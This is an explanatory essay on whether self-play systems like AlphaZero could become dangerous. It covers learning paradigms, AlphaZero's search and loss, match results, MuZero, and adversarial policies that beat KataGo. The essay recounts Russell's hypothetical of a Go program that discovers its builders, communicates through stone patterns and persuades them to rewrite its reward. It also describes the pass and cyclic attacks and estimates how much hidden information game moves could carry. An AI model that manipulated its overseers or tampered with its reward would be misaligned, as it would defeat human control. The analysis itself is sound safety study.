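# Could an AI that improves itself through unsupervised self-play become dangerous?

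## What "unsupervised" means, and what it does not

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in late 2017. DeepMind gave it the rules of each game but no records of human play, and it learned the rest by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues wrote in *AlphaZero* (2018) that it "taught itself from scratch". Researchers call this method self-play and have since applied it to language models that invent their own exercises. In 2025 and 2026, some proposed extending it to open-ended goals in the real world. Could a system that improves without human examples come to act against people?

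The public worry goes back to October 2017, some weeks before AlphaZero, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner that played only Go. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) described a long-standing ambition to reach superhuman performance "with no human input". In the trade press, Bicheno (2017) asked "Is it OK to start worrying yet?" in *Self-taught Google AI programme trounces previous human-taught one*, explaining that humans were now out of the loop. Silicon UK's *Google DeepMind AI No Longer Needs Humans To Learn* included the line "Skynet anyone?", after the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and predicted that the news would stir the fears of Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking.

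The meaning of "supervise" shifts during this argument, from showing a program the right answers, to setting its aim, to keeping it under control. The argument is roughly that the program needed no people in order to learn, so nobody supervised it. If nobody supervised it, nobody decided its aim. A more capable program of the same kind could therefore have any aim, including one that leads it to hurt us.

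*Self-taught, 'superhuman' AI now even smarter* (Le Roux, 2017), a report for the news agency AFP, quoted specialists who were calmer. Satinder Singh of the University of Michigan thought the result was "not the beginning of any end", because AlphaGo Zero knew very little and could do very little compared with people, or even with other animals. His reassurance depends on the narrowness of one program in 2017, so it does not extend to a broader system that learns in the same way.

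### Kinds of machine learning

In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer, usually from a person. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes each example as a pair (x, y), where x is an input and y is the answer the program should give. For example, x could be a photograph and y the caption "duck" or "no duck". The original AlphaGo learned partly this way, from a database of 160,000 games between very strong players, or 28 million positions (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2020). Each x was a position on the board, and each y was the move the expert chose.

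Unsupervised learning in the strict sense has no y's, so the program looks for structure in data that comes without answers. K-means, a standard method, could sort a shop's customers into clusters of similar people based on how often they visit and how much they spend. Nobody tells the program what the clusters are or whether it has found the right ones.

Self-supervised learning makes its own labels by hiding part of the data. For example, a program might get the words "the duck swam across the" and have to guess the hidden word, "pond". A person wrote "pond", but nobody had to label anything. Language models learn mostly by this kind of prediction. Researchers usually count self-supervised learning as a branch of unsupervised learning, as Lao (2026) does in *Position*, a position paper on computer vision.

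Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. When a program is learning a video game, for instance, the reward might be its score. In supervised learning, the program would be shown which button it should have pressed, but the score only measures how well it did. Reinforcement learning also differs from unsupervised learning, because its aim is to increase the reward, and finding patterns in the program's experience is only a means to that.

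*Unsupervised learning* (Graves and Clancy, 2019) compares three kinds of machine learning to the ways a toddler learns. Her grandmother may point out ducks to her (supervised learning) or applaud when she solves a wooden puzzle (reinforcement learning), but she spends most of the day exploring by herself (unsupervised learning).

Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) characterises it by agents' interactions with copies or past versions of themselves. In Go, each finished game brings a reward of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and training makes wins more likely. The idea predates DeepMind. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, also learned by self-play.

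Self-play is still called "unsupervised" partly because of the AlphaGo Zero paper. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote in one sentence that the program learned "solely by self-play reinforcement learning" and "without any supervision". They meant, correctly, that no human moves went into the training. The program's neural network does learn from pairs of inputs and targets, much as in supervised learning, but the targets come from the program's own search and the results of its games. Scientific American's *AI versus AI* also said that the system "learned without supervision". The usage persists in *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), a technical paper on language models, which presents self-play as a form of reinforcement learning and then credits AlphaGo and AlphaZero with superhuman results "without human supervision". This loose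 usage does little harm among specialists, but it misleads when someone draws conclusions from it about who is in control.

### Answers, objectives and oversight

People can supervise a learning system by supplying answers, by choosing the objective, or by watching it with the power to stop it.

AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without human answers. Silver and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It became better than AlphaGo Zero's network at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within the first 24 hours of training. Human answers had apparently helped the second network early on but limited how good it could get. Removing them therefore changes how good a system can get and how closely its play resembles ours, but doesn't by itself change the system's objective.

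People still chose the objective, the quantity that training pushes the system to increase. Graves and Clancy, who worked at DeepMind, point out that a human has to design the training signal in both supervised and reinforcement learning, whether it consists of labels or rewards. Lao argues that even learning from unlabelled images involves human supervision. A photographer centred the object in the frame, somebody else chose the picture for the collection, and the designers of the learning method decided which differences between pictures the program should ignore. Ignoring left-right flips, for example, is sensible for most objects but harmful for road signs. As evidence, Lao cites a family of image models called DINO, whose performance rose with more data as long as the pictures showed single objects, but fell when the extra data included more generic scenes. The models were tested on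 ImageNet, which is itself a collection of object pictures, so the choice of test may explain part of the fall. Still, the method evidently relied on people's habit of photographing single objects, which nobody had listed as supervision.

Every learning system involves human choices somewhere, so one can object that on this account nothing would count as unsupervised and the word would be empty. Lao accepts the premise but argues that it is a reason to say which choices people made. That seems right, and it matters for self-play outside games. A language model that practises on problems it creates may use no human-labelled data during that practice, but it starts as a network already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random play.

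Human oversight is a separate matter. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that "human in the loop" can refer to a person who labels training examples or to a manager who could override a hiring program's recommendation. They reserve "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system and intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) defines oversight more loosely, as supervision by at least one person who typically has authority to influence the system. The stricter definition is more useful for self-play, because authority is of little use to someone who can't follow what is happening. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days, or roughly nineteen every second. No one could have reviewed them as they happened, though anyone with access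 to the machines could have ended the run.

Whether a program learns from human answers does not determine whether people oversee it. AlphaGo Zero learned without human answers, but people set its objective and could switch it off. Silver and colleagues write that its training went on "without human intervention", but oversight depends on whether people could intervene, not on whether they did. By contrast, a lender might train a program to match its loan officers' past decisions, so that both the answers and the objective come from people. Suppose the lender then lets the program decide applications, and a clerk clicks "approve" on every decision without reading it. By Baum and Laux's definition, this program has no overseer, even though no decision can take effect without the clerk. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it runs outside anyone's control, although its training was supervised in the textbook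 sense.

The two cases share only a human objective. In principle, even that could be missing if engineers gave a program worked examples and watched it closely, but let it rewrite the formula it uses to score itself.

### What "its own objective" can mean

People who worry about self-taught systems often say that such a system "optimises its own objective". A few terms help clarify what this could mean, and Go can illustrate them. The *reward* is the number the program receives after a particular game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The *objective* is what the designers wrote down for training to increase. In Go, this is the program's expected reward, so increasing it means winning more often. The *policy* is the learned rule for choosing actions. The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) describes it as the probability of making each possible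 move in a given position. The *value function* is the learned estimate of how well things will turn out, which in Go means the chance of winning from that position. It is a forecast of the reward, which the rules determine, and it can be wrong. The *learned goal* is whatever the trained system in fact pursues. Nobody writes it down, and it may differ from the objective.

On the mildest reading, a system that optimises its own objective is using data it generated to get better at an objective people gave it. AlphaZero did only this. People can read the objective before training starts, and training does not change it. Any danger then comes from writing the wrong objective, or from giving the system more ways to act than its designers had thought through. Self-play makes such a mistake worse, since the system may quickly become very good at the wrong thing, and its skill is not limited to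 human level.

A system might instead choose its own tasks. *Hallucination Self-Play* describes earlier work in which a single language model alternately poses problems and solves them. Something outside the model can still decide which solutions are correct, but nobody chooses in advance what the model will practise, so it could pick up skills that no one asked for or thought to test. How far this can go depends on how the solutions are checked. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Scientific American in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero's approach would not work for problems like understanding language, which lack "a clear objective function". His forecast has turned out poorly for language models, but his reason has held up better. According to *Hallucination Self-Play*, most self-play work still targets areas such as code and mathematics, where a program can verify the answer.

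The most worrying reading of "unsupervised" is that the system changes the rule that scores it. A Go program allowed to do this could award itself +1 for every game, won or lost, and its average reward would be perfect while its play got no better. Once the system can change the rule, a rising score no longer shows improvement, and people's approval of the original objective is little evidence that they would approve of the current one. *Hallucination Self-Play* describes a borderline case, in which one model produces false statements for another to detect, and a frozen copy of the detector supplies the first model's reward. People chose that arrangement, but unlike the rules of Go, the scorer is a trained network that can make errors.

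Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a different distinction in 2017. He told Le Roux that AlphaGo Zero "might appear creepily autonomous" but was not programming itself. People had come up with the clever ideas that made it better, and he would start to worry when software did. Sandberg's test concerns who invents the learning method. A program could switch from human to machine-made methods and become more capable, perhaps much more, while still playing for the same +1. It could also keep its old method and rewrite its score, which would change what its training rewards.

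On any of these readings, the learned goal can differ from the objective, and behaviour alone may not reveal whether it does. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones, although its reward depended only on who won. Capturing may have been the best way to win that it had found so far, or, to the extent that a network at that stage pursued anything, it may have pursued captures. By seventy hours it no longer captured greedily, and its games were balanced fights over the whole board. This fits either explanation, since further training would have corrected both a weak strategy and a mistaken goal.

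## How AlphaZero learns by playing itself

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by repeatedly playing a game against itself, adjusting its neural network to fit what happened, and playing again with the adjusted network. AlphaGo Zero had used nearly the same loop, and over days of repeating it went from greedily capturing stones to playing balanced games across the whole board.

The network has two outputs. For any position, it returns p, a list of probabilities over the possible moves, and v, a number from −1 to 1 that forecasts the result for the player whose turn it is. So p is the policy and v is the value function. Both depend on the network's weights, the millions of adjustable numbers inside it, which researchers write together as θ. The loop runs like this:

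1. The weights start at random, so p and v mean nothing yet.
2. In each position, the program runs a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations and uses the network to decide which ones to examine.
3. The program draws a move at random, in proportion to how often the search visited each option.
4. It does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends.
5. The rules score the final position as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
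6. Training adjusts the weights so that p comes closer to the search's visit counts and v comes closer to the final score. The program then goes back to step 2 with the new weights.

Step 5 requires a more exact scoring method than human players need. Two people who finish a game of Go can usually agree on who owns which territory, but Silver and colleagues point out that the usual scoring conventions are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries. So they used Tromp-Taylor scoring, which a computer can apply to any final position. For chess and shogi, DeepMind set a maximum game length and counted longer games as draws.

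### The tree search

In training, AlphaZero's search for each move consisted of 800 simulations, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a path of moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The program runs the network on that position and passes the forecast v back along the path. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its average value shifts towards v. The sign of v flips at each turn, because what is good for one player is bad for the other. If the path reaches the end of a game, the program uses the game's actual score instead of v.

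At each point on the path, the simulation takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + k · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here, s is the position, and Q(s, a) is the average value from earlier simulations of move a. P(s, a) is the probability the network gave that move. N(s, a) counts the visits to that move, N(s) counts the visits to all moves from s, and k is a constant that controls how widely the search explores. The first term favours moves that have done well in simulations so far. The second favours moves that the network gave a high probability but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits.

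Suppose that k is 1.5 and the search has made 100 visits from a position with three legal moves:

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average value | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.3 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.2 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The next simulation tries B, even though the network gave A the highest probability. If B's average stays the same, about five more visits will shrink its second term enough for the search to try C, although C has looked worst so far.

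*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives an example. The network may at first favour a move that wins a pawn. When some simulations then reveal a dangerous reply, the move's average value falls, and later simulations explore a safer alternative.

After the simulations, the program computes π, the share of visits that went to each move. If 800 simulations gave three moves 560, 160 and 80 visits, π would be (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). During training, AlphaZero chooses its move at random, using these shares as probabilities, but in matches it plays the most visited move. Training also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities for the current position, so that the search may try any move. In AlphaGo Zero, the noise made up a quarter of the mix. Without this variety, a program that plays only itself could repeat a narrow set of games and miss good moves that it rarely tries.

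### The loss and one update

Each position in a finished game gives one training example, made up of the position, the search's proportions π, and z, the final score for the player whose turn it was. If White won, positions with White to move carry z = 1 and positions with Black to move carry z = −1. Training then changes the weights in small steps to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

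The first term is the squared difference between the result and the forecast. If a kind of position leads to wins half the time and losses half the time, the best v for it is 0.

In the second term, πᵀ log p means multiplying each move's share in π by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, then adding the results. Logarithms of probabilities are negative or zero, so the minus sign makes the term positive or zero. The term is smallest when p equals π, so minimizing it trains the network to predict the search's move probabilities.

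The third term is the sum of the network's squared weights multiplied by a small constant c, which was 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. It discourages large weights, which helps stop the network from memorising quirks of particular games.

Suppose the player to move in a position went on to win, so z = 1. The network had predicted v = 0.2 and given three moves the probabilities p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), while the search produced π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The first term of the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second, using natural logarithms, is 0.7 × 0.693 + 0.2 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.887. Without the weight term, the loss is 0.64 + 0.887 = 1.527.

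Training can reduce this total by raising v and by shifting probability to the first move. If v rose to 0.3 and p became (0.55, 0.28, 0.17), the two terms would fall to 0.49 and 0.850, for a total of 1.340. A real training step adjusts the network for 4,096 positions at once, so it may reduce the total less for any one of them. In this example, the second term cannot fall below 0.802, even if p matches π exactly, because the search spread its visits over three moves. Training could therefore remove only about 0.085 of the original 0.887.

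The loss doesn't measure whether the first move was best. The search may have been wrong, and the player may have won only because the opponent blundered later. The method relies on such errors averaging out over millions of games. An 80-move game also gives 80 different search targets (π) but only one independent result. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that this scarcity of results can slow the learning of the value function, and with it the improvement of the policy.

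### Why the search can teach the network

This looks circular, because the search relies on the network's p and v, and the network then learns from the search. How could the network learn anything it didn't already contain?

The search adds exact knowledge of the rules and a lot of computation, so it can work out exactly where the pieces end up after a move and the likely replies, then combine hundreds of forecasts from those later positions. A strong reply may be hard to foresee from the current position but obvious once it is on the board. Silver and colleagues argue that errors in the forecasts tend to cancel out because the search averages over them. Traditional chess programs instead assume best play by both sides and pass a single forecast back up the tree, so one large error can decide the move.

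The difference in playing strength is large. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, a gap of 200 points means that the stronger player should win about 75% of the time. AlphaGo Zero's network scored 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. With search, the same program scored 5,185. Braun found a similar pattern in chess, where one network scored 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move. (Ratings from the two experiments are not comparable with each other.)

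Training then builds some of the search's results into the network's first guess, and the next search starts from there. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (Grill and colleagues, 2020) classes this as a special case of generalised policy improvement, a standard reinforcement learning scheme in which a program repeatedly finds a better policy than its current one and adopts it. Anthony, Tian and Barber published much the same idea in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), some months before AlphaGo Zero. They call the search the expert and the network the apprentice, and they argue that the speed of learning depends on how much stronger the expert is and how closely the apprentice then matches it. The network can therefore gain no more in any one round than the search can add, which matters for whether such improvement could continue without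 limit.

The search only helps if the forecasts are accurate enough, and at the start they are random. The first useful information has to come from finished games, which the rules score correctly however badly both sides played. Forecasts for late positions probably become reliable first. Searches from slightly earlier positions can then use them, and so on back towards the opening. The program therefore teaches itself how to win, but it relies on rules supplied from outside to determine whether it has won.

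Playing against a copy also gives the learner an opponent of about its own strength. A beginner who played only champions would lose every game, and could predict the results almost perfectly by expecting defeat from every position. In self-play, even a weak player wins some games, so the results help show which positions are better. Plaat compares this to a school curriculum that moves from easy examples to hard ones, and credits it with much of the speed of AlphaGo Zero's training.

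The search can, it seems, be much smaller than AlphaZero's. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) trained a program that looked only one move ahead. It learned to value each position according to the best position the player could reach in one move, so information about final results spread back to earlier positions step by step. They tested it on Connect Four and a small version of the board game Hex, which have perfect solvers, so they could measure its errors exactly. The program learned more accurate values than their own version of AlphaZero, with much less computation. These are small games, and a deeper search still helped turn good values into good moves. But the result suggests that a large tree search is helpful rather than essential, and that self-teaching depends more on exact rules and a true final score,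 which the simpler program also had.

### The runs of 2017 and 2018

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee 36 hours into a three-day training run and went on to beat it 100–0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network on 29 million games over 40 days, and it beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

AlphaGo Master is the more informative opponent. It had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but its training started from human games and it also used features designed by hand. Its defeat is further evidence that human examples gave no lasting advantage, although the hand-designed features may explain part of the gap.

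A program that trains against itself could in principle get stuck in a cycle, with each version beating the last but losing to an older one. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network therefore had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best network before replacing it in self-play. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played with its latest weights. It also did not use the symmetry of the Go board, which had let AlphaGo Zero turn each position into eight training examples, because chess and shogi have no such symmetry. Since chess games can be drawn, AlphaZero maximised its expected result, whereas AlphaGo Zero had maximised its probability of winning.

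DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, so the chess network cannot play shogi. The algorithm was the same for every game, with almost all its settings unchanged. Each network started from random weights and trained for 700,000 steps. This took nine hours and 44 million games for chess, and twelve hours and 24 million games for shogi.

AlphaZero famously overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, after four hours of training. But DeepMind used 5,000 of its specialised chips, called TPUs, to generate the self-play games. A single TPU would have needed about five years to generate as many games as all 5,000 did in nine hours.

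The first match results, in December 2017, were disputed. AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It also beat Elmo, the world champion shogi program, with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* quotes Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, who called the chess result "not particularly meaningful". Both programs had a fixed minute for each move, so Stockfish could not use its routines for spending extra time at critical moments. It was also a year-old version, running with more parallel threads than anyone had properly tested and too little memory for storing positions it had already analysed. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions, but he did not doubt that AlphaZero played at a superhuman level.

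AlphaZero used thousands of chips to generate its training games, but ran on a single machine with four TPUs in its match against Stockfish. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura confused training with play when he objected that AlphaZero was running on a Google supercomputer while Stockfish had the equivalent of a laptop. The two programs did run on very different hardware, though, and there is no exact equivalence between the two kinds.

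DeepMind reran the match for the final paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), and gave Stockfish the same number of processor cores as in the computer chess world championship. ChessBase, a chess news site, lists further changes, including more memory and access to tables of solved endgames.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
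|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's threads | 64 | 44, on 44 cores |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84% of games, while AlphaZero's share of wins fell by almost half. Chess24 reported that some critics had gone further, implying that Stockfish might have won in fair conditions, but the second match doesn't support that. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of opening moves, and it beat the standard version even with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. In shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, and in Go, it won 61% against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

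Silver and colleagues report that repeated training runs of AlphaZero reached similar strength, but Plaat wrote in 2020 that outside groups trying to reproduce AlphaGo Zero had spent much of their time on tuning. Such training has since come to require far fewer resources than DeepMind used. Braun trained his chess network from random weights in two and a half days, on a single machine with eight graphics processors, using 3.25 million games. With search, the network scored slightly better than even against Stockfish 13, a later version than the ones AlphaZero faced, although Braun capped the number of positions Stockfish could examine per move.

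### What changes during training

Three things change as AlphaZero trains:

- The weights change with every update, and the policy and value function change with them.
- The opponent changes too, because it is always the program's own latest network.
- The data changes as new games replace old ones. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned only from its most recent 500,000 games.

Three other things stay as people set them:

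- The rules of the game stay the same. The search uses them constantly, but no move and no update can alter them.
- The score stays the same. A win is worth +1 in the first game and in the last, so training cannot redefine what counts as winning.
- The learning algorithm stays the same. People wrote the search, the loss and the schedule for shrinking the training steps, and AlphaZero has no way to rewrite them.

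## What the rules of a game fix, and what they leave open

Because AlphaZero cannot change its rules or its score, one can argue that it is harmless, however strong it becomes. The argument applies to closed games such as chess, shogi and Go, whose rules define every position, every permitted move and every result exactly. A closed game has four parts:

- A set S of states. A state holds everything the rules need in order to decide what may happen next. In Go, this includes earlier positions as well as the stones on the board, because most rule sets forbid a move that would repeat one.
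- For each state s, a list A(s) of legal actions.
- A transition function T, where T(s, a) is the state that follows when a player takes action a in state s.
- A final score z(s) for every state in which the game is over. The two players' scores add up to zero.

A programmer can write all of this in a short program, which is rarely possible for tasks outside games. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos called games "a very, very unusual thing". Chelsea Finn, who was then working on robot arms at Berkeley, said the successes of self-play had all come in settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world".

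### Four premises

The argument that AlphaZero is harmless goes like this:

1. Code outside the network computes the score.
2. The program can do nothing except make legal moves.
3. Its inputs and its search contain nothing but the board.
4. Nothing outside the board affects the score.

If all four are true, AlphaZero can raise its score only by playing better. It can't act on people and has no information that they exist. The argument holds whatever goal training gave the program, so nobody needs to look inside the network to check. But how much of it would still hold if the program became far more intelligent and its setup stayed the same?

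Training changes only the network's weights, so the scoring code would stay the same. This is no longer true if engineers change the setup, for example by using a second network to decide who won or by letting the program edit its own files.

The list of moves would not grow either, so however clever the network becomes, it has no output that means "send an email". Loukides (2017) drew a similar lesson in *Artificial intelligence*, advising "Don't give your AIs guns." His example was a DeepMind game in which programs gathered virtual apples and could briefly disable each other with a laser. He was not surprised that they fired when it helped them win.

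But a short list of actions does not guarantee small effects, because effects also depend on who is watching. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points, so one move can carry about 8.5 bits of information. A program that plays both sides of a 200-move game could in principle encode about 1,700 bits, or a couple of hundred characters of text. AlphaGo's moves have already changed what people do. Plaat notes that human players who study its games now take inspiration from them, though nobody thinks AlphaGo chose its moves to have that effect.

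Under the rules of Go, nothing outside the board affects the score, but when a computer runs the game, other things can. An engineer could edit the scoring code, and in a timed match, a player with a winning position can lose by running out of time. AlphaZero's network can't exploit the engineer's access, because it has no information about engineers and no obvious way to reach one. A more intelligent program might work out that things outside the board can affect its score.

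### Could it discover a world outside the board?

Silver and colleagues encoded each position for AlphaZero using only the basic rules of the game, and its search moved from one legal position to the next. The network never received any facts about computers or people, but this doesn't settle whether a more intelligent network could have worked out that they exist.

Loukides saw no reason for an AI to learn that its universe contains anything besides bits, since machines "only learn what we tell them to learn". This has not held up as a general claim. Language models also receive nothing but bits, yet they have learned a great deal about people by predicting text, although nobody labelled which words referred to people. Human writing contains information about the people who wrote it, and a model that picks up on that information predicts the next word better.

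His claim is much stronger for AlphaZero. The games it learns from are generated by the rules and its own network, so they contain almost no information about anything else. Training rewards the network only for predicting the search's moves and the game's result, and a theory about who built the computer would not help it predict either.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes how a game-playing program might still learn about the world outside its game. He accepts that AlphaGo cannot tamper with its reward, because it has no information about the code that decides whether it has won and its moves affect only the simulated board. He attributes this to an artificial separation between the program and the world, and to AlphaGo being "not very intelligent".

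He then imagines a more intelligent program, AlphaGo++. It notices that the board cannot explain everything, such as what carries out its decisions or where its opponent's moves come from. By experimenting, it works out the laws of the computer it runs on, then infers that somebody must have built it. It tries out patterns of stones to see whether its builders can interpret them, develops a language of patterns, and persuades them to reprogram its reward so that it always gets +1. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains until they collapsed.

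AlphaGo++ could raise its average reward by reprogramming the reward, but not by playing better. Its opponent is a copy of itself, so it wins about half its games however good it becomes.

Russell calls wireheading "the inevitable conclusion" for a sufficiently capable program designed to maximise its reward signal. That seems too strong if the program is AlphaZero with a better network. To experiment, a program has to remember what it tried and what happened. AlphaZero's network retains information between games only through changes to its weights, and those changes favour better predictions about Go. The opponent's moves would not be mysterious either, since the network is trained to predict them. The last step also needs people who watch the games, understand the patterns and agree to change the code.

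Russell stipulates that AlphaGo++ has a design closer to that of a human-level AI, so his story is about a different kind of program from AlphaZero, one that would look for explanations even when they did not help it play. The story shows that a list of legal moves is weak protection against such a program if people are reading the moves. It gives little reason to expect that more training at Go would turn AlphaZero into such a program.

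He is more concerned about tasks in which the program can reach the source of its reward. In slides on the Future of Life Institute's website (2017), Russell argues that rewards in a real reinforcement learning problem come from the environment, so the program can hijack whatever generates them. He proposes that the program treat the reward signal as evidence about the true reward. A Go program built this way would treat +1 as evidence that it had won. It would gain nothing by fixing the signal at +1, because the signal would then no longer indicate whether it was winning.

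### MuZero and the learned model

AlphaZero's search relies on exact rules, which most real tasks lack. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Quanta Magazine that there is "a huge difference" between a perfect model of an environment and a learned estimate of one. DeepMind's MuZero, which followed AlphaZero in 2019, plans with a learned estimate.

MuZero has three learned functions. One turns the current position into a hidden state, which is a large set of numbers. Another takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The last takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, like AlphaZero's network. To look ahead, MuZero applies the second function repeatedly, so its search doesn't use the rules after the first step. The search may include illegal moves beyond that step, although MuZero can play only legal ones.

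During training, MuZero takes a position from a past game, predicts several moves ahead, and compares its predictions with what happened. It then adjusts all three functions to better predict the search's move probabilities, the rewards and the final result. The hidden state doesn't have to look like a board or contain enough information to reconstruct one. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari games, for which DeepMind gave it no rules.

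This weakens the third premise of the argument. AlphaZero's search contains only legal positions because its programmers wrote it that way, but MuZero searches using a learned model, which can represent whatever helped it predict. In Go, the model probably still represents only the game, since information about anything else would not improve its predictions. If the input were a camera feed from a busy kitchen, the model would have to represent the cooks to predict well.

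MuZero predicts results while it plans, but the real game still determines whether it won. If its model wrongly forecasts a win from some position, the program plays towards that position, loses, and gets −1. Training then corrects the forecast. A program can therefore learn its own model of the world without gaining control over how it is scored.

### A superhuman program that amateurs can beat

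The argument from closed games does not show whether a program plays well in every position. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states. AlphaGo Zero's 29 million training games contained perhaps six billion positions, so its network had to generalise to nearly all possible states.

In theory, self-play is a good way to find mistakes, and idealised forms of it provably reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, told Quanta Magazine that whenever a program discovers something, "your opponent immediately uses it against you". *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested a real program by attacking KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero.

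They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its move in any position, but could not see its weights. It started from random play and trained against frozen copies of KataGo, first early versions and then stronger ones as it improved. AlphaZero's search uses its own network to predict the opponent's moves, but the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves.

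The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It secured one corner and scattered a few stones in territory that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, which would give KataGo the win. But the games used Tromp-Taylor scoring, which does not remove stones merely because they are doomed, so KataGo got no points for territory that still contained them. Wang and colleagues had turned off KataGo's options for human-style play, and KataGo had trained on essentially the same rules under which it lost, so it was not simply playing by human conventions.

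The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. But the ban created a new weakness, because in some Go positions whoever moves first in a certain area loses stones. In one example, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, whereas the patched version had to move and would lose by 25.5.

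A new adversary trained against the patched program learned the better-known cyclic attack. According to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. The adversary then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from the outside and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

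This adversary beat the patched KataGo in 95.7% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. More search helped, but the unpatched KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million simulations per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer.

The adversary is so weak at Go that even amateurs beat it. Yet one of the researchers, an expert player, learned its attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. The attack also worked, less often, against two other Go programs that the adversary had never trained on. AlphaZero itself is probably vulnerable too. Wang and colleagues cite a separate attack by Timbers and colleagues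 that won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero using 800 simulations per move.

### Attempts to fix KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. This soon protected KataGo against the original adversary, but the adversary started winning again after researchers trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two of their own. In the first, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the second, the researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's network did.

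| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Defender's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic positions, May 2023 version | 47% | 4,096 |
| Practice on cyclic positions, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice on cyclic positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds against an adversary | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

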